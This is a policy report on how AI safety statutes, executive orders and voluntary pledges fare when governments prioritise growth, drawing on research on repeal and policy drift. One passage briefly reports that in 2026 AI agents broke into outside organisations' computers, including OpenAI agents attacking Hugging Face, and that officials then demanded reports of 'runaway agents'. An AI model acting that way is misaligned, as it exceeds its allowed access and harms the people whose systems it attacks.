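# How AI Safety Laws Fare When Governments Turn to Competitiveness and Growth

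## AI safety statutes and the turn to competitiveness

An AI safety statute is a law passed by a legislature to prevent harm from artificial intelligence by placing duties on those who build or use it. The European Union adopted the broadest one, the AI Act, in 2024. California and New York followed in 2025 with narrower laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators often identify these models by the computing power used to train them.

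Legislators did much of their work on AI safety statutes in the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Within two or three years, many of the same governments had shifted their priority to investment, growth and their national position in the AI industry. This report calls that shift a competitiveness turn and examines whether safety laws survive it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the main American state AI laws in 2024. By the summer of 2025, he was supporting a federal moratorium on laws of that kind, as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The EU has since postponed and narrowed parts of its AI Act. The participants seldom agree on whether such changes took away a protection that people needed or repaired a bad law, and calling them "rollbacks" doesn't settle the question.

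### Who can undo what

How easily a government can back out depends partly on the kind of instrument it chose. To amend or repeal a statute, it has to win a vote in the legislature again. Regulations under a statute are easier to change: a minister or agency writes the detailed rules with powers that the statute grants, and can usually rewrite them after a consultation, without a new vote. (The EU muddies the vocabulary here. It uses the word "regulation" for laws that apply directly in every member state, so the AI Act is formally a regulation, although the European Parliament and the member governments passed it as a statute.)

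An executive order is weaker than a statute because it only directs the president's own officials, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A voluntary commitment can lapse without anyone cancelling it. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed a pledge to curb AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference.

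The Biden White House never thought voluntary pledges would be enough, according to Ben Buchanan, who helped write the ones it obtained from AI companies in July 2023. He said in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that Biden issued his executive order for that reason. The order lasted less than fifteen months.

In practice, the instruments depend on one another. The AI Act requires makers of frontier models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. These duties are worded so broadly that companies look to a separate, voluntary Code of Practice for the detail. Officials could therefore cut back the Code without amending the Act. An instrument can also keep its influence after it loses legal force. Biden's order has been revoked, but its computing-power threshold became the reference point for most state bills and a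 benchmark for the EU's negotiators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Licence, risk assessment, disclosure

Laws also differ in what they require companies to do. A licensing regime forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. A duty to assess risk requires a company to look for dangers in its product and usually to reduce them, but the company can then proceed without approval. A duty to disclose is lighter because the company only has to publish or report what it does about safety, and readers can judge those measures for themselves.

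Neglect affects these duties differently. Suppose a government that has lost interest in safety cuts the regulator's staff by half. Under a licensing regime, applications pile up, products are delayed, and the industry has reason to complain, whereas under a duty to assess or disclose, products go on sale as before and hardly anyone notices the missing inspectors. A licence should therefore be harder to erode quietly, but it should also be a more tempting target for open repeal, since every delayed product is an argument against it. AI law offers almost no evidence on which effect is stronger, because the licences proposed for frontier AI were never adopted.

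In 2023, licensing powerful AI models was close to a mainstream idea. OpenAI advocated it publicly. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, called for a licensing regime covering both the models and the computing power behind them. In June, the executive director of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. On 8 September, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley announced a framework for a US AI Act, whose first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Congress never enacted the framework, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still lists it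 as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper from the same summer, distinguishes three ways to get companies to follow safety standards: voluntary certification, legal mandates that a supervisory authority enforces with fines after a breach, and a licence that the company must hold beforehand. A licence could be required for deployment, as with medicines, which a company can't sell until they have been tested. It could also be required for development, which is rarer, though American law requires a special certificate for flying experimental aircraft and makes most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens register and submit to inspection. The argument for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally, or test them on small groups, long before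 the public sees them.

The paper is more cautious than its reputation as a call for licensing might suggest. It reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warns that rules made too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators without enough expertise may be captured by the companies they oversee, and that compliance costs may entrench incumbents. Although the paper favours regulation, it already contains much of the later case for loosening AI laws.

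Western legislators then passed laws on risk management and disclosure. CSIS found that every framework it compared called for companies to write a safety protocol, publish it (often in redacted form), assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and act against the dangers they find. None of these measures requires a company to get a licence. Even for systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider in most cases checks its own compliance before putting the product on the market. Legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from the California and New York bills before they were final, but kept it in Illinois.

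CSIS sees a pattern of moderation, in which the most burdensome American bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This matters when interpreting a law's survival, because a government gains little by repealing a statute that mostly writes down existing practice. Such a law may last because it requires so little of companies.

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Filing is formally a notification, but officials examine the model first and companies wait for them to accept the filing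 before launching, which makes it much like a deployment licence. The Measures have no equivalent for development, since they exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. The assessment also concentrates on forbidden content, especially political content, rather than the risks Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind. Because the Measures are administrative rules, the officials who wrote them can relax them without a legislature's approval. They had already softened the rules before they took effect. The draft of April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

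China has one system that comes close to licensing, but in Chinese politics a new majority hardly ever tries to undo an earlier legislature's law. Evidence on how licensing fares when a government changes its priorities therefore comes mostly from older industries, namely banking, nuclear power and aviation.

### The turn, with dates

The turn began earlier than many accounts suggest. In 2022, France proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and asked for self-regulation instead, so that European companies could compete. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI start-up founded in the meantime, and notes that it came a year before Trump's re-election.

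In September 2024, weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi delivered a report on European competitiveness commissioned by the European Commission. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, was one of Europe's most respected figures. He attributed much of Europe's lag behind the United States to its weakness in technology and called for about €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. His argument was about growth in general, but he counted the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, among the burdens on young companies.

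The AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 centred on safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and very large investment announcements accompanied it. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. That same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission gave up its proposed rules on liability for AI harms. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said she wanted to cut red tape and boost competition, and was not bowing to Vance.

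A few months later the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and also tasked it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The G7's language changed too. In 2023 its members agreed a code of conduct that covered risks such as self-replicating models. According to Kraus, their 2025 statement on AI for prosperity does not contain the word "safety".

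Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, repeats the verdict of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, that every major power chose innovation over safety. That is hard to dispute as a description of what leaders said, but it overstates what happened to the law. The liability rules that the Commission dropped had never been in force. Neither the British nor the American institute ever had the power to give companies orders, and by Sanger's account the British one, under its new name, is today far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart. American states continued to legislate throughout 2025. Even the Trump administration, which complained of "onerous regulation" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, called in the same document for "constant vigilance" against unforeseen risks from AI. A government's change of vocabulary is a fair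 warning that it may weaken or repeal its statutes next, but not evidence that it has already done so.

### A partial swing back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

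That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) broke into the computers of outside organisations, in several cases during security tests that had gone wrong. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that disclosed such incidents. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

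By September, members of both American parties were proposing AI safety measures, as LaCasse described in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar revived licensing, this time from the left, with a bill to ban superintelligence and require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in November.

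Other proposals stop short of a licence. They would require the government to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a licence would require the company to show that it is safe. Under the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, would make the Commerce Department take its evidence to a federal judge before it could stop a release. Hawley, the co-author of the 2023 licensing framework, was by then promoting a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) observed that this position put him at odds with much of his party.

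Trump moved much less. He called the warnings a hoax. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he defended light regulation as a way to stay ahead of China. But in late September he signed a safety accord with the leading AI companies. Sanger found that it was close to Biden's 2023 pledges and that its one real addition was the companies' agreement to let outside experts into their development process to warn of dangers. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

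In October, a new White House task force told AI companies to report runaway agents immediately or face the consequences, and it was again unclear whether this was pressure or law. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* took it for a binding order. A month later, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting.

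In a September poll cited in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. By early December, though, Congress had passed none of the safety bills. Democrats will take over both houses in January 2027. The seat counts in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) give them comfortable majorities, but far short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto on their own.

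## What it means for a statute to last, and how often laws do

The number of years between a law's passage and its repeal is the simplest measure of how long it lasts, but a poor one, because legislatures seldom repeal major laws outright and a law can lose most of its force while its full text stays on the books. Political scientists haven't agreed on a better measure. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on EU climate policy, collects several definitions. Some scholars call a policy durable if it persists without significant change. Others look for the political strength to resist cuts, and a few also want the policy to grow stricter over time. The chapter itself separates a policy's instruments, goals and outcomes, since one can fail while the others last.

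An AI safety statute works by placing duties on companies, so it makes sense to define its durability as the degree to which those duties remain in force, applicable and enforced after political priorities change.

### Four levels

A legal duty can last at four levels. Its text lasts as long as the words that create it remain law. The duty applies once its start date has passed, and from then on a company that ignores it is breaking the law. An authority enforces it by looking for breaches and penalising them. Finally, the duty changes behaviour if companies act differently than they would have without it.

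The law exists to change companies' behaviour, but behaviour is the hardest level to observe because it requires guessing what they would have done without the law. A statute that mostly writes down existing practice, like the modest American laws that CSIS described, could stay in force for decades under a diligent regulator and change hardly anyone's conduct. A law can also affect behaviour outside the period when it applies, since companies often hire compliance staff in advance and some keep their new procedures after a repeal because customers or foreign governments still expect them.

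Durability differs from strictness. A law that requires a one-page annual report might survive for forty years and still do less good than a ban on a profitable product that lasts for three. If the ban prevents ten units of harm a year, it prevents thirty in total, and a mild law that prevents half a unit a year would need sixty years to match it.

A statute's text may have to change for its duties to last. Suppose a law covers every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and these models fall outside the law. Unless the legislature lowers the threshold, the law's duties will apply to a smaller share of dangerous models, even though no one voted to narrow them.

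### Three awkward cases

If a legislature postpones a law's duties by two years a few weeks before they are due to apply, the text survives but the duties have not yet bound anyone. At the level of application, the law has failed for as long as the delay lasts. The amount of protection lost depends on what happens afterwards and on when the danger falls. If the duties then apply for twenty years to a fairly steady risk, about a tenth of the law's protection has been lost. If most of the danger falls within the two-year delay, most of the protection has been lost. A delay to a fixed date is also milder than one that ends only when some condition is met, such as the publication of technical standards, because whoever controls the condition can decide when the duties apply.

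A law that no regulator has enforced is harder to judge. Zero fines could mean that every company complies or that nobody has checked. Inspections, requests for information and staff numbers are better evidence than penalties. Even an unenforced law may influence behaviour, since a company's lawyers can't rule out that a government will be keener to enforce it in five years' time, and a business customer may demand proof of compliance. A later government can revive the law without a new vote. For those reasons a dormant law is worth more than a repealed one, though it has plainly failed at the level of enforcement.

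In the third case, the legislature repeals a statute and puts its main duty into another act. The statute would appear on a list of repealed laws, but the people the duty protects may notice no difference, provided that the new act covers the same companies, gives some authority the same powers over them and leaves no gap between the two laws. If the new act keeps the duty but covers half as many companies, the duty has survived but the legislature has narrowed it. It therefore makes more sense here to track the duty than the statute.

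### Erosion or correction

Erosion is any loss of protection, however it happens. People who vote to weaken a law usually call it a correction, and sometimes they are right. One way to tell is to check whether legislators had learned something new about the risk or the cost since the law passed, or whether the facts had stayed the same while the government came to care more about growth.

A government may drop a legal duty because it has learned that the duty costs more than expected, or because it now gives more weight to that cost. Let B be the harm that the duty prevents, C its cost to the economy in the same units, and w the weight that the government gives to that cost. The government will support the duty as long as B is greater than w × C. Suppose that B is 100, C is 60 and w is 1 when the law passes. If experience then shows that the true cost is 120, a government with unchanged priorities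 will want to drop the duty, and it will have corrected a mistake. If B and C stay at 100 and 60 but w rises to 2, the weighted cost is also 120, and the government will also want to drop the duty. The two amendments could be identical, so readers can't tell from the text which reason applied.

In practice, both sides dispute B and C. It helps to look at timing. If a government justifies a cut with a cost estimate that legislators already had when they passed the law, the estimate isn't new information. It also helps to check whether the remedy fits the evidence. If companies show that a reporting form takes ten times as long to fill in as officials predicted, that is a good reason to shorten the form but a weak one for exempting half the industry.

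The test has limits, and some of them support the case for weakening a law. Giving growth more weight can be legitimate, because voters are entitled to prefer jobs to caution and to elect a government that agrees. The original law may also have given growth unusually little weight. If legislators acted on thin evidence in the alarm after a scandal, a later government may only be returning to the balance that people strike in calmer times. The test would still class the change as erosion because no new evidence prompted it, even though the law itself had little evidence behind it.

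But the evidence is biased against keeping safety rules, because compliance costs appear in the first year's accounts while a prevented disaster leaves no record. A government that responds only to what it can measure will therefore keep finding reasons to cut rules. When disasters are rare, a few years without one are also weak evidence of a law's effect. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a law, there is still about a nine in ten chance that none will occur in five years.

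### The routes

Repeal is the most visible of several ways to undo a law. Political scientist Jordan Ragusa listed others in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010): a later government can amend the law, cut its funding or let its temporary provisions expire, and courts can strike it down.

Michael Bauer and colleagues, in *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), sort strategies for dismantling policy by whether politicians take an explicit decision and whether they want the public to notice. In active dismantling, politicians openly repeal or cut a policy and claim the credit. In arena-shifting, they hand the decision to another body, such as an agency or another level of government, which then takes the blame. In dismantling by default, they make no decision, and inflation or new technology weakens the policy. In symbolic action, they loudly announce cuts but don't carry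 them out. Some of what leaders said against AI rules in 2025 has so far been symbolic action.

Much of the research on how laws slowly wear down is by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, who studied the American welfare state. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) define drift as a change in what a policy achieves because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. Usually, realistic updates are available, but opponents have the means to block them. In 1992 and 1994, bills to reform American labour law had majorities in both houses of Congress, but a minority of senators stopped them with the filibuster, a procedure for preventing a final vote. The filibuster also makes existing laws harder to repeal. In a field that changes as fast as AI, obstacles that protect a safety law from repeal may also cause it to drift by blocking updates.

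James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010) list drift alongside three other kinds of gradual change. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, legislators add new rules that change how the old ones work. In conversion, officials keep the rules but use them for a different purpose, often by reinterpreting vague terms. Opponents who lack the votes to replace a law are more likely to add a layer or let it drift. Where officials have wide discretion, opponents can weaken the law without changing its text.

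Applied to AI safety statutes, these accounts yield the following routes.

| Route | What happens | Level that fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature deletes the statute or some of its provisions | Text |
| Narrowing | The legislature exempts some systems, companies or harms | Text |
| Expiry | The legislature lets a sunset clause run out | Text |
| Postponement | The legislature moves the date on which a duty starts to apply | Application |
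| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law | Application |
| Court ruling | Judges suspend a duty or strike it down | Application |
| Conversion | Officials rewrite guidance or reinterpret vague terms | Application |
| Layering | A new law gives the regulator a competing aim, such as a growth objective | Enforcement |
| Starvation | The government cuts the regulator's money or staff | Enforcement |
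| Non-enforcement | The regulator stops looking for breaches | Enforcement |
| Drift | Nobody updates the rules as the technology changes | Behaviour |

Researchers have good data on repeal and amendment, which leave a public record, but far less on underfunding, non-enforcement and drift. The figures on how long laws last therefore tend to make them look more durable than they are.

### How often laws die, and when

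Government programmes end sooner than agencies do, though political scientists once thought programmes were close to immortal. Herbert Kaufman made that case in 1976, after finding that only about 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. Within twenty years, about 15% had ended. Those that lasted a decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

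Most such programmes spend public money, and the people who receive it will defend them, while a safety statute costs particular companies money and gives everyone else a small benefit. *The Quest for Durability* argues that regulatory policies of this kind tend to create opponents, which should make them less durable than welfare programmes. If that is right, 4–5% a year is probably a low estimate for AI safety laws.

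Ragusa, who studied repeals, also found that the risk to landmark American laws rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined. He took a standard list of such laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when Congress first repealed part of each. He used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance of an event in each period among the laws that have escaped it so far. The risk of repeal was about 25% lower when different parties controlled the branches of government, and 20% lower when the party that had passed the law kept a majority in at least one chamber. No AI safety statute is yet three years old, so if they follow this pattern, their years of greatest risk are still to come.

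However, Ragusa counted the loss of a single provision as a repeal. In 2010 he applied his model to Barack Obama's new health-care law, which he guessed had 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of some repeal during the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule that many Democrats also disliked. This counted as a repeal by Ragusa's measure but hardly affected the law's main purpose. A long AI statute would look fragile by the same measure because it has many provisions that could be repealed.

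Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later counted only major repeals. Their article *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* lists 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that these repeals come in bursts, when a party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1994. In their statistical model, described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the politicians who passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically.

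The evidence is less clear on whether a broad coalition makes a law last longer. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined when Congress amends significant laws. It found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, which could protect their preferred policy from later change. Ragusa found nearly the opposite for repeal, with laws passed under divided government lasting better over a long enough period. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Ragusa's later study with Birkhead found something similar: a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party.

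The findings are compatible, because amendment and repeal are different events. A compromise leaves issues unresolved, and later Congresses return to them. A party-line law may be more coherent, but it gives the other party a reason to repeal it. A bipartisan AI law might therefore be amended often but have a fairly low risk of repeal. Maltzman and Shipan also count amendments that strengthen a law, so by their measure a safety statute that Congress regularly updated for new models would look less durable than one it left unchanged.

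### What survives a change of president

Most executive orders are never revoked, though they might be expected to be the most fragile instrument because undoing them takes no vote. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 to relate an order's lifespan to its features and to the changing political climate. Other researchers have since extended her data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of them. On average, an order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party.

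Much of that apparent durability comes from orders that did their job long ago and that no president has bothered to cancel. In 1986, Ronald Reagan used a single order to cancel more than 360 others, which his White House called "obsolete or inactive". That order accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and her main results weaken without it.

The later researchers also separated orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those to sell land or release secrets, from orders that need continuing action. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. In 2015, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment from local police forces. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this made no practical difference because the police had already handed the equipment back and the Defense Department had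 scrapped much of it.

Most AI safety duties are of the more fragile kind. A company has to test each new model and report each new incident, but it can stop once the duty ends. Disclosure is a partial exception, because test results that have already been published stay public.

### Would the law have passed anyway?

A high survival rate doesn't prove that passing a law made a lasting difference. If nearly everyone wanted the law, a later legislature would probably have passed it anyway. To address this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Whether a measure gets 49.9% or 50.1% of the vote is largely luck, so any later difference between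 the two groups is probably due to whether the measure passed.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Passage raised the chance that a policy was in effect by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. So about half of the policies that passed and were in effect a century later were there because they won the vote, and the other half would have been adopted anyway.

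Freitas-Groff's explanation is that an issue is unusually prominent when it reaches the ballot, and afterwards politicians and voters stop paying attention to it. He found no evidence that the policies built up their own support, which counts against theories that laws last by creating defenders. The policies were less likely to last if they had attracted a lot of news coverage, directly affected many people or left room for bargaining, as tax rates do. In a smaller sample from Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

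This is the best evidence that laws can outlive the majorities that passed them, but it applies poorly to AI. Attention to AI has grown since the first statutes passed, and computing thresholds and start dates are easy to bargain over. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as in effect if some version of it remained on the books, so his figures measure whether the text survived and provide little evidence about enforcement or behaviour.

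### From yearly risk to a lifespan

Small yearly risks add up. If a law has the same chance p of serious weakening every year, the share of such laws still intact after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% a year, which is close to the figure from Berry, Burden and Howell, about 60% are intact after ten years (0.95¹⁰). At 15%, about 20% are (0.85¹⁰). Half the laws have been seriously weakened after roughly thirteen and a half years at 5%, and after a little over four years at 15%. AI safety statutes are too new and too few to estimate a rate for them.

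The risk also varies from year to year. Suppose it is 2% in ordinary years and 30% in each of two years when a government turns to competitiveness. After ten years, about 42% of the laws would be intact, compared with 82% if all ten years were ordinary. Getting through a short period of political danger can therefore matter more to a law's survival than lowering the risk in all the ordinary years.

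The percentages are also based on treating each law's fate as independent, but a turn to competitiveness threatens many laws at once. An average survival rate of 60% could mean that nearly all of a country's AI laws survive under one government and very few under another, so a legislature that passes ten can't count on keeping six.

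## Why a government weakens a law it passed

Before a government passes a safety law, it usually knows the law will be costly, because the companies that will have to pay say so. The cost alone can't explain why the government weakens the law two years later. Either something else must change in between, or the government must come to see the same cost differently. Economists and political scientists have offered five explanations, mostly without AI in mind, and each faces a serious objection.

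### Who pays and who gains

Suppose an AI law prevents €1 billion of harm a year across the EU and costs ten companies €50 million each. The benefit is twice the cost, but is only about €2 for each of the EU's 450 million people. Few people will spend an afternoon defending €2 a year, but a company facing a €50 million bill can sensibly spend several million on lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In *Policy Persistence* (1995), Coate and Morris build on Olson in their model of why policies last. They assume that only the firm lobbies, because the policy costs each citizen too little to make organising worthwhile.

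According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), companies also have close relationships with decision-makers, and technical and legal staff who help them shape drafts, comment on rules and fight over interpretation in court. Regulators who are short of AI specialists need some of that staff's expertise, so they can't simply shut the companies out.

But Coate and Morris point out that an interest group strong enough to keep a policy in place should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place. By the same reasoning, companies that can weaken a safety law should have been able to stop it from passing. Olson's logic explains why there might be too few safety laws, but not why a legislature would pass one and then weaken it.

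Companies sometimes support regulation, but their support may not last, even if it is sincere. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the interests of the regulated companies, along with the more favourable view that rules make long-term investment more predictable. Either could explain why OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. By March 2025, OpenAI was warning the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, counts OpenAI among the companies that use rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules.

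### Fading attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a five-stage cycle in public attention to a problem. At first, experts worry about the problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from what causes the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored and turn to a newer issue. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

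The affected companies stay interested because the law still costs them money. A legislature may therefore pass a law while the public is alarmed and consider amendments when few people outside the industry are watching. This difference in attention fills the gap in Olson's account.

Yet Downs wrote that institutions and programmes created at the peak of public attention almost always persist. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This is good evidence that government involvement outlasts public alarm, but weaker evidence that legal duties do, because the count includes closures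 and reorganisations and doesn't measure enforcement.

Public support can also outlast public attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of American opinion polls and found that people had largely stopped listing pollution among the biggest problems but still supported environmental protection. Inattention may even protect a law. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Zach Freitas-Groff notes that policies likely to attract more interest after a referendum are somewhat less likely to last.

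Fading attention may also mean that people are judging the risk more accurately. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that vivid, politically prominent dangers can lead regulators to overreact to some risks and neglect others.

### New majorities and changed minds

The majority that passed a law can lose an election or change its mind. In 1989, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle called this coalitional drift. This report uses "coalition drift" to mean a change in the membership or preferences of the majority behind a law. Coalition drift differs from the policy drift that Hacker studied. According to *A Race for the Regs*, a new coalition can overturn the old law, but may find it easier to use budgets and legislative oversight to make the agency carry out the law differently.

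Legislators can guard against this by giving the agency more independence, but an independent agency may pursue aims that the original majority didn't share either. Horn and Shepsle saw a trade-off between the two dangers, so a legislature can't fully protect its law from both.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Biden's executive order on AI as an example of how elections disrupt safety policy when new leaders put competitiveness first. This example makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because most executive orders survive a change of president.

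Some of the clearest reversals on AI, including those by Jared Polis and by France, happened without a change of leader. If coalition drift includes changes of mind, citing it amounts to little more than saying that the government weakened the law because it no longer wanted it. Drift explains a reversal only if we also identify what caused the drift, such as an election or the rise of a national champion like Mistral. Drift can also make policy stricter, since a new majority may care more about safety than the old one did.

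### Promises that a later government won't keep

A government can have good reasons to promise to keep a law and later have good reasons to break that promise, even if its aims never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains this with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says that it won't pay for dams. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

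The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and V the social value of the result. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past, and the government chooses π₂ so that

∂V/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂V/∂π₂ = 0.

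If the government could bind itself in advance, it would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The policy people expect can change what they do before it takes effect. Unless the value of that change happens to be zero, a government that chooses the best policy in each period gets a worse result than one that keeps to a plan. This is true even if the government is neither foolish nor short-sighted.

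AI laws can run into the same problem. Suppose a law requires companies to test their models from a certain date. Companies that expect a postponement don't prepare. When the date arrives, few are ready, and enforcing the law would take useful products off the market. The government's best choice may then be to postpone the law, as the companies expected. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the idea to another kind of safety rule, the prudential regulation of banks.

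Kydland and Prescott suggest making economic rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. Many AI laws also apply only after a long delay, but this can make them easier to change. Under Kydland and Prescott's proposal, every change would have to wait, including a postponement, so a last-minute postponement would come too late to help companies that hadn't prepared. If a legislature can amend an AI law immediately, opponents can use the delay to persuade it to weaken the law before it applies.

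The ability to go back on a law is also useful. Kydland and Prescott's central case assumes an agreed aim and policymakers who know the effects of their actions, and neither assumption holds for AI. A law that nobody could change might preserve a badly chosen computing threshold for decades. A legislature might also decline to pass an AI law that it thought it could never undo. In Coate and Morris's model, politicians may reject a policy that would benefit everyone in the short run because they correctly fear that it will outlive its usefulness.

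### Rivals abroad

Competition between jurisdictions makes a strict law look like a bigger disadvantage. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race, and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". Reddy describes the race as a loop in which a government that feels insecure supports its AI industry, the industry becomes more capable, and rivals feel less secure and do the same. Visible harm and public demand for oversight work against this loop, but harm appears slowly and lobbying grows with investment. ORF Middle East argues that the drive to win is overriding commitments to responsible innovation, especially among the leading AI powers.

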